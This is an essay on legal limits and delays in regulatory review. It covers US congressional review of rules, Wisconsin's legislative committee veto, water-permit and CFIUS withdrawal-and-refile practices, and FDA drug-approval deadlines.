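Nine of the 128 came from agencies that had been exempt from OIRA review until 2025. The FCC submitted one of them, a proposal on positioning and navigation technology, on 2 March. The 90 days ended on 31 May and a 30-day extension would have ended on 30 June, but the proposal was still on the list in July. The SEC's proposal on crypto assets had waited 121 days, and a final rule from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had waited 314.

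The 28-day limit does not seem to bind in prominent cases. All three of these rules reached OIRA after the October memo and remove or weaken existing regulation, at least to judge by their titles:

| Rule under review on 19 July 2026 | Date received | Days waiting |
|---|---|---|
| EPA rule on expiry dates for existing regulations | 24 November 2025 | 237 |
| Forest Service repeal of limits on development in roadless areas | 6 March 2026 | 135 |
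| EPA repeal of carbon pollution standards | 14 May 2026 | 66 |

The exception for complex or contentious rules may well cover them. Bolton and his co-authors found that a president could not easily speed up priority rules like these when OIRA was short of capacity.

Very long reviews are now much rarer than in 2013. Only one rule on the July list, a Social Security proposal, had waited more than a year, at a year and one day. This is probably partly because the administration was only eighteen months old and had started with few pending drafts of its own. The list gives each rule's arrival date, but not whether anyone has extended the review, who asked for the extension or why.

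## Legislatures that review rules before or after they take effect

Many legislatures that let agencies write detailed rules keep some way to block them. In the United States, Congress can overturn a rule that has passed White House review, but both chambers must vote against it and the president must sign their resolution. In the European Union, either the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can reject some kinds of rule on its own and can give itself more time to decide. In Wisconsin, until July 2025, as few as four state legislators could hold up a rule for years.

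### Why one chamber cannot have a veto

From the 1930s, Congress passed many laws that let one chamber, or even a committee, cancel an official's decision. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya who had stayed in the United States after his visa expired, because of the hardship it would cause. Under one of these laws, either chamber could overrule the judge's decision until the end of the following session. The House did so in December 1975, days before the deadline, without a debate or a recorded vote.

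In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the House, acting alone, could not take away Chadha's right to stay in the country. The Constitution requires a law to pass both chambers (bicameralism) and then go to the president to sign or veto (presentment). The majority held that Congress must follow both steps whenever it changes the legal rights or duties of people outside the legislature.

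The ruling matters for waiting periods because a long enough hold works like a veto. If a committee can delay a rule until the committee is satisfied, it can stop the agency from acting and keep the public under the old rule without cancelling anything, even though nobody has passed a bill.

The Court still accepted some delays. It compared what remained of the immigration law to a "report and wait" law, under which officials tell Congress what they plan and then wait for a set time. In 1941 it had approved such a wait for the federal courts' rules of procedure. Both chambers and the president had agreed to that wait in advance, and Congress could stop the rules during it only by passing another law. A statute can therefore safely set a fixed waiting period, but a wait that one part of the legislature can prolong at will is open to the same objection as the House's veto.

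Justice Byron White, who dissented, counted nearly 200 laws with similar vetoes. He argued that agencies already made rules with the force of law, and that Congress should be free to attach a condition when it gave them that power. Judges in Wisconsin took up his argument forty years later.

### How sixty days became nine months

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must report a rule to Congress before the rule can take effect, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2021) explains. A major rule, generally one that affects the economy by $100 million or more a year, then cannot take effect for at least another 60 calendar days. The wait ends early if either chamber rejects a resolution disapproving the rule, and the president can waive it in an emergency.

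If both chambers pass a resolution and the president signs it, the rule loses all effect, even if it has been in force for months. The agency also may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same" form unless a new law allows it. A successful resolution is therefore much harsher than a delay, because an agency that made one mistake in a rule may lose the chance to correct it.

Neither chamber can vote itself more time. But the period for overturning a rule is separate from the 60-day wait and usually lasts longer, because Congress counts the days differently. A member must introduce the resolution within 60 days of continuous session. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2018), this count includes weekends and holidays, and leaves out only the days when a chamber is away for more than three days under an adjournment resolution. Congressional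 leaders can therefore pause the count by sending members home under such a resolution, or keep it going by holding a token session every few days.

The Senate has a separate 60-day period during which the Act lets a simple majority pass a resolution after at most ten hours of debate. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. This fast track counts only days on which the Senate meets, so it usually lasts several months. *Congressional Review of Agency Rulemaking*, a guide from the Administrative Conference, notes that a resolution introduced on time has no deadline for a vote during the same Congress. Without the fast track, however, a minority of senators can usually block it.

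The periods begin again if an agency reports a rule with fewer than 60 Senate session days or 60 House legislative days left in a session of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act*. The law treats the rule as if it had arrived on the fifteenth such day of the next session. The cut-off depends on how often Congress meets, so agencies can only estimate it in advance. In 2024 it fell in August, more than five months before President Biden left office.

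An EPA rule issued under Biden missed that cut-off by a few weeks. It required factories that emit persistent poisons such as mercury to keep meeting the stricter standards for large sources even if they cut their emissions enough to count as smaller ones. The American Action Forum, a conservative policy institute, dates the rule to 10 September 2024 in its tracker. Sixty calendar days from then would have ended on 9 November, four days after the presidential election. Biden would almost certainly have vetoed a resolution against his own agency's rule, so opponents had little reason to seek one.

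Because of the reset, the new Congress could treat the rule as if it had arrived around the start of February 2025. The Senate passed a resolution against it on 1 May and the House on 22 May. President Trump signed the resolution on 20 June, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *CRA By the Numbers 2025* (2025). That was 283 days after the EPA issued the rule, which was already in force.

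The Act mostly matters when the presidency changes parties, since a president rarely signs a resolution cancelling a rule that the administration has just made. Ballotpedia (2025), an online encyclopedia of American politics, counts 22 resolutions signed in 2025, compared with 20 in all earlier years. Trump has signed 38 of the 42. The delay for major rules probably matters less than the reset, because a new majority can cancel a rule long after the delay has ended.

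### Clocks that start years late

Some of the 2025 resolutions went well beyond the reset. If an agency never reports an action to Congress, the Senate may start the count when the Congressional Record publishes an opinion from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that the action was a rule. A member who wants to overturn an old, unreported decision can therefore seek a new review period by asking the GAO for an opinion.

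Congress used this route against several Bureau of Land Management plans for public land. In the table, the date of the original EPA rule comes from the American Action Forum, and the dates of the three original land plans come from Jones and Revesz (2026), *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025*.

| Action | Agency acted | President signed the resolution | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
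| EPA rule on reclassified factories | 10 September 2024 | 20 June 2025 | 283 |
| Land plan for Miles City, Montana | 20 November 2024 | 11 December 2025 | 386 |
| Land plan for central Yukon, Alaska | 12 November 2024 | 11 December 2025 | 394 |
| Plan for the National Petroleum Reserve, Alaska | 25 April 2022 | 5 December 2025 | 1,320 |

A new administration can also start the review period by sending Congress an action its predecessor took. In February 2025, the EPA's new leaders sent Congress three Biden-era waivers that let California set its own limits on vehicle emissions. The GAO advised that the waivers were not rules. Congress still passed resolutions overturning them, which Trump signed in June.

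The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) studied every resolution signed that year and concluded that Republicans had read the Act so broadly that its limits now meant little. It called this approach unlawful and warned that it could disrupt countless settled decisions. Defenders of the land resolutions have a reasonable answer, at least on timing. Agencies must report rules before they take effect, and if unreported rules were safe from review, agencies could escape the Act by not reporting them. But the Bureau had not treated such plans as rules under the Act, and the companies, towns and conservation groups that relied on them could not have known that the review period had not started. A time limit on requests to the GAO would protect them without rewarding an agency that failed to report.

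The argument does not cover the California waivers, which Congress's own auditor had found were not subject to review. In February 2026, Brugger reported in *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* that the effort to widen the Act showed no sign of slowing.

### Objections in the European Union

The EU treaties explicitly allow a legislative veto, so the problem in *Chadha* does not arise there. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law may let the European Commission fill in or change its non-essential parts through delegated acts. The law may provide that a delegated act takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within a set period. To object, the Parliament needs a majority of all its members, including those who are absent, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which is a large share of governments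 that together represent most of the EU's population.

The period for objecting varies from law to law. Under the EU's 2010 directive on intelligent transport systems, it is two months, and either the European Parliament or the Council can extend it by two more without giving a reason or obtaining the other's consent. Many laws let the act take effect at once if both say early that they will not object.

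In 2019 the Council used the extra time to reject a Commission act on how cars should exchange safety warnings with each other and with roadside equipment. The act, adopted on 13 March, favoured a technology based on Wi-Fi, which some carmakers had already developed, over one based on mobile phone networks. The Parliament voted on 17 April not to object. The original two months would have run out in mid-May, but the Council extended the period and rejected the act on 8 July, so it never took effect. Rejection required the votes of at least 21 of the 28 governments.

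The extension gave the governments time to settle a technical dispute between industries, which they needed because most of them took more than two months to reach a position. The extension was also capped, so the Commission knew that by mid-July the act would either have failed or be free to take effect.

The high threshold for objections matters as much as the length of the review period. In 2022 the Commission proposed to count some nuclear and gas projects as environmentally sustainable investments. The parent law, the Taxonomy Regulation of 2020, allowed four months for objections and two more on request. On 6 July, 278 members of the Parliament voted to object and 328 voted against. The objection needed 353 votes, so it would have failed even if no one had voted against it. Opponents could have sought the two extra months, but nothing suggests that they would have found another 75 votes.

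An EU institution can easily delay an act for a short time, but it needs broad support to stop one. In Wisconsin, legislators could delay a rule with a few votes, and there was no limit on how long they could delay the most controversial rules.

### Wisconsin's committee

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Tony Evers v. Howard Marklein* (2025) lists the stages a state agency's rule must clear before it reaches legislative committees. The governor approves an outline, the agency estimates the economic effects, and the legislature's lawyers review the draft. The agency then hears the public, and the governor signs the final text. The rule then goes to the standing committees, which each cover a subject such as agriculture, and afterward to the Joint Committee for Review of Administrative Rules.

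The joint committee has ten members. A majority of them is enough to hold a meeting, and a majority of those present could stop a rule, which is how four legislators, or three percent of the legislature, could do it. They had several ways to add time:

| Power | What happened to the rule | When the hold ended |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause | It waited 30 days after reaching the joint committee | The committee could waive the pause, or extend it by 30 days or, between sessions, until the legislature next met |
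| Objection | It could not take effect | When a bill supporting the objection failed, by the end of the legislative session |
| Indefinite objection | It could not take effect | Only when the legislature passed a bill allowing the rule |
| Suspension | It stopped applying after it had taken effect | When a bill supporting the suspension failed |
| Repeated suspension | It stopped applying again | Never, if the committee kept renewing the suspension |

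An ordinary objection had to rest on one of seven grounds, such as a conflict with state law or "undue hardship", which together were broad enough to cover most policy disagreements.

The committee had started in 1966 with much less power. It could suspend only rules already in force, needed six of its nine members to do so, and had to introduce a bill to repeal the rule. If that bill failed, it could not suspend the rule again. In 1979 the legislature let the committee object to rules before they took effect, and in 2017 it let the committee object indefinitely and suspend a rule more than once. The 2017 changes removed the cap and meant that a rule under indefinite objection stayed out if the legislature did nothing, whereas inaction had previously let rules through.

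### Two rules that waited

In February 2020 Governor Tony Evers, a Democrat, approved a rule that treated conversion therapy, which is meant to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, as unprofessional conduct for therapists, counsellors and social workers. The joint committee, which had a Republican majority, objected in June. The legislature passed no bill to support the objection, and the rule took effect in December 2022.

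About six weeks later, on 12 January 2023, the committee held a hearing. Twenty people supported the rule and two asked the committee to suspend it. The committee suspended it by six votes to four. The legislature again passed no bill, so the rule returned in April 2024, though the committee could still suspend it again. The court put the total delay at about three years, although the dates it gives add up to nearly four.

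The other rule updated the state's building code for commercial property, including its standards for fire safety and accessibility. The Department of Safety and Professional Services finished its work in May 2023, and the joint committee objected indefinitely on 29 September. It cited, among other reasons, a poor economic analysis and a failure to follow the legislature's intent. Adam Neylon, a Republican co-chair of the committee, said the code went "far above and beyond" that intent, according to PBS Wisconsin's *Evers, Republicans and the fight over state government power*. The legislature never voted to allow the code, and the hold was in its 22nd month when the court ruled.

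The legislature did not pass a law against the rule in either case. Evers could have vetoed such a law, and his opponents would have needed two-thirds of each chamber to override him. The committee could delay both rules without that vote because its delays did not go to the governor.

### The court's ruling

On 8 July 2025, four of the seven justices struck down all five powers. Chief Justice Jill Karofsky's majority opinion adopted the reasoning in *Chadha* as the test under Wisconsin's constitution. By blocking the building code, the committee had prevented the department from carrying out a duty the legislature had given it. It had also suspended the ban on conversion therapy, so therapists could lawfully offer a treatment that their licensing board had prohibited. The committee had changed the rights and duties of people outside the legislature without a vote of both chambers or the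 governor's signature.

The majority overruled *Martinez* (1992) and part of a 2020 decision because the constitution "does not contemplate temporary violations of its provisions". In *Martinez*, the court had let the committee suspend a rule for three months, largely because the suspension was temporary. The rule allowed employers to pay some migrant workers less than the minimum wage, so the committee was protecting workers against an agency. In the overruled part of the 2020 decision, the court had reasoned that if one three-month suspension was lawful, two were as well, although an endless series would not be.

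The majority also struck down the automatic 30-day pause on the same reasoning. It objected that the committee could choose when a rule took effect, since it could release the rule early or extend the pause to 60 days. It likened this to a "pocket veto", in which an executive kills a bill by leaving it unsigned. This part of the ruling is harder to defend than the rest. A committee that fails to act within a fixed 30 days has decided nothing, and the legislature and a governor had agreed to the wait by enacting the statute. The majority could have struck down the power to extend the pause and left the pause in place. It cited a 1997 Missouri ruling against a 20-day pause, but it did not discuss the report-and-wait laws that the US Supreme Court had accepted in *Chadha*.

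Justice Brian Hagedorn agreed only that the indefinite objection to the building code was unconstitutional, because *Martinez* required a hold to end unless the full legislature and the governor acted. He would have decided nothing else, since the ban on conversion therapy was already back in force. He also thought the majority had contradicted itself. It struck down the pause by treating rulemaking as executive business that legislators could not interrupt, but struck down the suspensions by treating changes to a rule as lawmaking.

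Justices Annette Ziegler and Rebecca Grassl Bradley would have kept all the committee's powers. Ziegler wrote that the legislature had given agencies broad authority on the condition that it could oversee them, and that the court had removed the condition while leaving the authority in place. If every change to legal rights needed approval by both chambers and the governor's signature, she argued, agencies could not make rules either. Bradley quoted White's dissent in *Chadha* to make the same point. She thought the constitution forbade the legislature to delegate its lawmaking power, but that as long as courts allowed it to, they should at least preserve the checks on that power.

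The majority never really answered the charge of a double standard, but that does not mean a committee should have the veto. Even if agencies make rules with power delegated by the legislature, that power belongs to the whole legislature, and four committee members are no more the legislature than an agency is. An agency also has to justify a rule to the public and stay within the statute, while the committee could get its way by doing nothing.

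### The democratic case for delay

Defenders of the committee point out that voters elect legislators but not the officials who write rules. In *JCRAR Co-Chair Neylon Issues Statement on WI Supreme Court Ruling*, Neylon complained that the court had stripped the legislature of its oversight of "unelected state agency bureaucrats". He had earlier warned that agencies would become a "super-legislature". A building code can cost businesses as much as a tax, and legislators who must answer for that cost have a fair claim to see the code before it takes effect.

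Delay is also a realistic tool for part-time legislators with small staffs. Few of them can read every rule, and by the time they pass a bill to reverse one, companies may have bought the equipment the rule requires. A pause gives legislators time to hear complaints and ask the agency to change the text. Agencies that expect a pause may also consult legislators earlier, which would not appear in a count of blocked rules.

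This is a good argument for a wait with a deadline but a much weaker one for an indefinite wait, because voters cannot easily hold anyone responsible for a bill that never reaches a vote. The European design keeps the time for reflection but requires opponents to have a majority at the end. Under the American Act, Congress must also persuade the president to agree, which protects agencies well until the presidency changes hands.

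Wisconsin was also unusual. In a brief opposing its committee's veto, Miriam Seifter, Rob Yablon and six other legal scholars told the court that the veto's breadth made the state an outlier, according to the State Democracy Research Initiative's *Evers v. Marklein II*. Seifter and Yablon direct the initiative, which is at the University of Wisconsin.

### After the ruling

The court left the legislature free to narrow an agency's powers by passing a law. In *Evers v. Marklein II*, a note for legislators from their own legal staff, Grosz (2025) added that legislators could also challenge rules in court. But he could not say whether the remaining stages of legislative review were constitutional, because the standing committees' review also delayed rules, by up to 60 days, and the court had said that even a brief interruption was unconstitutional. Grosz advised that agencies could avoid trouble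 by continuing to wait for the committees' review.

Governor Tony Evers of Wisconsin told state agencies not to wait for the legislature's standing committees to review their rules. By September 2025 agencies had sent 12 rules for publication without that review, and legislative leaders ordered the state's publishing office to hold back those that the committees had not finished reviewing. Evers sued to have nine of them published (Spears, 2025, *Gov. Tony Evers sues Legislature over rulemaking again*). The two Republican leaders replied that no court had ever questioned the standing committees' review.

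A county judge, Nia Trammell, ruled for Evers on 7 May 2026. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Evers Wins Another Battle Over Agency Rulemaking* (2026) reports that she held that a standing committee, like the joint committee, cannot pause a rule. Wisconsin's legislators could previously hold rules indefinitely, but unless a higher court disagrees, they can now do so only by passing a law.

Opponents of Wisconsin's ban on conversion therapy have turned to the courts instead. Shortly after the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that a similar ban in Colorado violated a therapist's right to free speech, a conservative law firm demanded that Evers lift Wisconsin's ban. He refused, and the firm said it would respond in court. The ban remained in force.

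## Restarting a clock that has a legal limit: water permits and foreign investment

Wisconsin's committee could hold a rule for years because the legislature had removed the limit on its delays. Congress has set firm limits on two other kinds of review, but the reviewers often need more time. A state has at most a year to decide whether a federally licensed project meets its water standards. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments led by the Treasury, normally has 90 days to examine a foreign purchase for risks to national security. Officials and applicants got around both limits by having the applicant withdraw its request and submit it again. Courts have stopped states from arranging this for water permits, but it is routine in foreign investment reviews.

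### A year to act

Section 401 of the Clean Water Act applies to anyone who needs a federal licence for a project that may discharge into navigable waters. ECOticias' *Some states and Tribes opposed it* (2026) lists hydropower dams, pipelines, bridges and dredging among these projects. The applicant must ask the state, or in some places a Native American tribe, to certify that the project will meet local water standards. The federal agency cannot grant the licence if the state refuses, and it must include in the licence any conditions the state attaches to its certification.

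A state loses its power to block a project's federal licence, or to attach conditions to it, if the state does not act "within a reasonable period of time (which shall not exceed one year)" after receiving the request. Lawyers call this waiver. The project still needs the federal licence.

A year can be too short, because the state must give public notice and may be waiting for studies that only the applicant or the federal agency can produce. A state that is not ready in the eleventh month can certify the project on the evidence it has, refuse, or let its power to decide lapse. If the applicant withdraws and resubmits its request, which most would rather do than be refused, the state seems to get another year.

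### Twelve years on the Klamath

The leading case is *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses hydropower dams. The 1954 licence for a series of dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California expired in 2006. The owner, PacifiCorp, wanted to keep the upper dams and decommission the lower ones, because bringing the lower dams up to modern environmental standards was probably not worth the cost. It asked both states for water certificates that year and kept running the dams on yearly interim licences.

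In 2010 PacifiCorp, the two states, farmers, conservation groups and several tribes signed a settlement that aimed to decommission the dams by 2020. PacifiCorp accepted interim environmental measures, and the states agreed to put their reviews on hold. Every year, PacifiCorp sent a one-page letter withdrawing and resubmitting the same request. The settlement depended on federal money that never came, so some of the parties negotiated a new plan in 2016.

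The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, had signed neither agreement. In 2012 it asked FERC to declare that the states had waived their power. FERC called the delay regrettable but refused, because it considered each letter a new request with its own one-year limit. By the time the case reached the court, 27 of the 43 licence applications before FERC were waiting for a state's water certificate, and four of those had waited more than ten years.

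The court ruled for the tribe on 25 January 2019, more than twelve years after PacifiCorp's first requests. It held that the letters "were not new requests at all" and that the states' "deliberate and contractual idleness" was a failure to act. California and Oregon had therefore lost their authority to rule on the requests. States worried that a strict one-year limit would force them to decide on incomplete applications, but the court noted that PacifiCorp's applications had been complete for more than a decade. It did not decide how different a second request must be to start a new one-year period.

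FERC had warned that a waiver would achieve nothing, because the agency would have to refuse the licence and PacifiCorp would then need new certificates to remove the dams. The court replied that practical concerns could not override the statute, and that the tribe would at least get a chance to return to the negotiations. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 9 December 2019, according to Troutman's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Clean Water Act Section 401 Case*. The lower dams were removed in 2023 and 2024.

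PacifiCorp had agreed to all of these delays, which would have been enough to allow them if the limit protected only applicants. The court treated the limit as also protecting the federal licensing process, and the applicant could not give up that protection.

### Who suggested the withdrawal

Courts have applied the limit even to short extensions. New York asked a pipeline developer to agree that the state had received its request 36 days later than it had, which would have left time for public comment. In *New York State Department of Environmental Conservation v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2021), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the parties could not change the deadline by agreement, so New York had waived its power over the pipeline.

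Just over three months later, the Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result in *North Carolina Department of Environmental Quality v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2021). The case concerned McMahan Hydroelectric's wish to operate a small dam built in 1874 at Bynum, on the Haw River.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March 2017 | McMahan asks North Carolina for a certificate |
| 26 April 2017 | The state asks for a water-monitoring plan and for FERC's environmental assessment |
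| 20 February 2018 | McMahan withdraws its request and reapplies |
| 25 October 2018 | FERC finishes its assessment |
| 11 February 2019 | McMahan withdraws and reapplies again |
| 20 September 2019 | The state certifies the project with conditions, and FERC grants a licence without them |

FERC ruled that the state had waived its power in March 2018, a year after the original request. It cited two emails from state officials, one explaining how to withdraw and reapply and another reminding McMahan to do so. FERC took these as proof of a coordinated scheme like the one on the Klamath, although FERC itself did not finish the assessment the state needed until October 2018.

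The court disagreed and ordered FERC to reissue the licence with the state's conditions. McMahan itself had raised the idea of refiling both times, and the officials had only answered its questions. They had worked on the application throughout and could easily have refused it if McMahan had not withdrawn. FERC had excused a power company in Maine based on very similar emails, and had held in a Vermont case that a state keeps its power when an applicant withdraws on its own initiative to avoid conditions it dislikes.

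This is convincing on the evidence, but the distinction between an applicant's idea and a state's is hard to enforce. If a state official mentions in month ten that the certificate will not be ready, the official has not asked for anything, yet any applicant will understand what to do. The court saw the opposite risk, that applicants could trick a state into waiving its power just by asking about the procedure.

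The judges also doubted that a state has to reach a final decision within the year. Congress required the state to "act", and they thought significant work on the request might be enough. They left the question open and acknowledged that no appeals court had adopted this reading. This reading would protect a diligent state from a late federal assessment, but it would greatly weaken the limit, since a state that asked for a study in the second month could then take as long as it liked.

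### A ban on asking

Federal rules on the practice have changed with each administration. In 2020 the EPA barred states from asking applicants to withdraw. It dropped the ban in 2023 and proposed changing the rules again in January 2026 (EPA, 2026). The final rule, which it announced on 2 December 2026 (EPA, 2026), restores the ban and takes effect on 2 February 2027.

Mondaq's *The Pendulum Swings Back* reports that the proposal would also end the automatic six-month extensions in the 2023 rule. Separately, FERC's *Establishing Reasonable Period of Time and Clarifications Regarding Clean Water Act* (2024) guarantees states a full year to review every FERC project, although the statute would allow FERC to set a shorter period.

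The EPA now also decides when the year begins. In 2018 the Second Circuit rejected New York's argument that its year began only when its officials considered an application complete, because they could then keep asking for information indefinitely. The 2023 rule let states add to the list of documents an applicant had to supply. The new rule has one national list, and the year starts when the state receives everything on it. A state can still ask for other information, but the year will already have started.

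EPA head Lee Zeldin said that some states had "weaponized this process to block or delay projects" for reasons unrelated to water. The 27 backlogged applications in the Klamath case show that delays were common, but not what caused them. PacifiCorp wanted its delay, and at Bynum the state was waiting for FERC.

States will probably refuse more often as a result. The Second Circuit suggested in 2018 that a state short of time could deny a request "without prejudice", which leaves the applicant free to apply again. A new application after a refusal gets a new year, so the project may wait as long as it would have under the old practice. But the applicant then has a formal decision, with reasons, that it can challenge in a state court.

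### The committee's 120 days

CFIUS reviews foreign purchases that could give a buyer control of an American company or access to sensitive technology or data. Under the timetable Congress set in 2018, the committee has 45 days to review a full notice and another 45 to investigate if it still has concerns. It can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. If it cannot resolve a risk, it sends the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it. The longest possible wait is 120 days. Companies with simpler deals can instead send a short declaration, which the committee assesses in 30 days.

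The law generally allows companies to close a deal during the review, though the committee can order them to wait. Most wait even without an order, because the president can force a buyer to sell what it has bought.

Government shutdowns pause the committee's deadlines. Three lapses in funding paused them for more than 120 days in all, according to *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a summary on the website of the law firm Wiley. Together, these pauses lasted longer than the whole statutory process is allowed to take.

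Refiling is the more common source of delay. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that companies withdrew and refiled 18 percent of notices in 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 25 percent in 2025. The committee received 209 notices in 2024 and 207 in 2025, according to Steptoe's *Insights from the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*, so the number refiled rose from about 42 to about 52. About 55 percent of the 2025 notices, or 114, went to an investigation, which is the second 45 days. The refiled cases were probably all among these, because companies rarely need more time before then. If so, nearly half of the investigations ran out of time.

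These cases distort the committee's other figures. It counts a refiled notice as a new one, so the 325 filings of 2024 covered only 277 separate transactions, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS Trends, Tactics and Transformations from the 2024 Annual Report*. Chinese investors filed the most notices that year, but investors from France, Japan and the United Arab Emirates each accounted for more separate transactions, so Chinese buyers must have refiled unusually often. The official durations also understate how long reviews take, because they leave out the days when the clock was stopped. On that measure, the committee cleared 67 percent of deals within the first 30 or 45 days.

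### Why foreign buyers agree to start again

If the committee tells a buyer on day 85 that it still has doubts, the buyer could insist on the deadline, but the committee would then probably send the case to the president with a recommendation to block it. The president's order would be public, and courts have very little power to review it. If the buyer asks to withdraw and refile, and the committee agrees, the two sides get up to 90 more days to negotiate safeguards, such as an American board for a sensitive factory. Chinese merger officials relied on a similar fear of refusal before 2022.

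A buyer also gains little from an expired deadline. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) notes that the committee can at any time call in a deal that it has not cleared, so the buyer needs a clearance to be safe. A company whose merger waiting period expires also has no approval, but the antitrust agencies would have to win in court to undo its deal, whereas a foreign buyer could face an order from the president.

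Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy US Steel for $14.9 billion in December 2023. On 31 August 2024 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States wrote to the companies that the deal threatened the supply of American steel. Both main candidates in that November's presidential election had said that US Steel should stay in American hands, so a decision in September would almost certainly have been a refusal. The committee let the companies withdraw and refile in September, which moved the decision past the election.

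The committee still could not agree, and on 23 December it sent the case to President Biden, who blocked the deal on 3 January 2025. The companies sued. President Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the purchase in June, on conditions that included a special share giving the government a veto over some decisions. The companies completed the deal on 18 June 2025, eighteen months after announcing it.

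Refiling did not win Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel a clearance in 2024, but it may have saved the deal, since they were still fighting for it when the presidency changed hands. PacifiCorp also stood to gain from delay, because it could keep running its old dams. The two cases differed in who could enforce the limit. A state that misses its one-year limit loses its power to decide, and FERC, which has its own licence to issue, can declare that loss even if the applicant never asks. The Hoopa Valley Tribe could also take the question to court. When CFIUS runs short of time, the companies asking to withdraw are the only ones with much reason to hold it to its deadline.

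## Drug review deadlines and the safety of what they let through

Outsiders can rarely tell whether extra time leads to better decisions, because nobody learns how a merger or a foreign purchase would have turned out after a longer review. The evidence is better for medicines, because once a regulator approves a drug, patients take it, doctors report side effects, and the regulator issues new warnings or takes the drug off the market. Before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced no penalty for deciding late on a new drug. Since then it has had target dates tied to funding, and researchers have used that change to study how reviewers decide as a deadline approaches.

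### Thirty days before a trial

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the FDA its laboratory results and a plan for the trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the trial may begin thirty days after the FDA receives this application, or sooner if the agency allows it, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that the trial may not proceed. Without a hold, the trial can go ahead on day thirty even if the FDA hasn't finished its review, just as a merger can when its first waiting period expires.

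The FDA needs a reason to put a trial on hold. The grounds in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* include an unreasonable and significant risk to the volunteers and too little information in the application to judge the risk. The second ground lets a reviewer order a hold because information is missing, even without evidence of danger.

A clinical hold has no maximum length. When the company has dealt with every issue and asks to start, the FDA must answer within 30 calendar days, but it can keep the hold in place, according to its *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds; Confirmation of Effective Date* (1999).

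When the FDA drew up these procedures in 1987, one comment proposed that it should not impose a hold until the company had used up its appeals, except where volunteers' safety or rights were at stake. The FDA defended its procedures as suited to a process that "gives reviewers little time to decide". Under the proposal, many trials would have started before the appeals were decided.

### A target date for approval

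After the trials, the company applies to sell the drug, and the default reverses: the drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that help fund the reviewers, and in return the FDA promises to act on 90 percent of applications by a target date. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and the current programme expires on 30 September 2027, according to the industry lobby group BIO (2026). In 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs, so it had good reason to meet its targets.

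The target for most new drugs is ten months, or six for priority drugs, which treat serious conditions or improve significantly on existing treatments. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the count starts on a filing date 60 days after submission, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. A company that applied on 2 January 2026 would have a filing date of 3 March and could expect an answer by 3 January 2027, or by 3 September 2026 for a priority drug.

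The FDA may move the target back by three months if the company submits a major amendment during the review. The FDA's examples include a major new study of safety or effectiveness. The standard application from January would then have a target of 3 April 2027. A reviewer who becomes worried in month nine cannot use this extension unless the company submits an amendment substantial enough to justify it.

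The FDA can meet its target by approving a drug or by sending the company a letter explaining why it cannot approve the drug yet. If the company resubmits, the agency gets another two months for a minor resubmission or six for a major one. A drug can therefore wait indefinitely for approval even if the FDA answers every submission on time. American states can similarly meet their deadlines by refusing a water certificate "without prejudice".

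### Approvals before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has led much of the research on these dates. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues examined 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still under review.

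Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, the chance of approval in month six was eight times as high as in month four. By month eight it had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before 1992, approval was less likely in month six than in month four or month eight. Standard drugs at first had a twelve-month deadline, and their approvals bunched in month twelve. After a 1997 law shortened the deadline to ten months, the chance of approval in month ten rose sharply. How hard the drugs were to review cannot explain why the bunching moved when the law changed.

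The drop after the deadline also makes sense. Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007) point out in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* that a drug that has missed its date can no longer count towards the 90 percent, so the agency has much less reason to hurry. Congress could have set a target for the average review time, which would have kept some pressure on late cases.

### The 2008 study and its corrections

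Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the first results on safety in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before the deadline with all the others, counting how many the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons or gave a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, drugs approved close to their deadlines were more than four times as likely to run into such trouble. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug evaluation, replied that the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready" and that the deadlines were "guidelines". Earlier that year, another FDA official had told managers they could miss a deadline if necessary.

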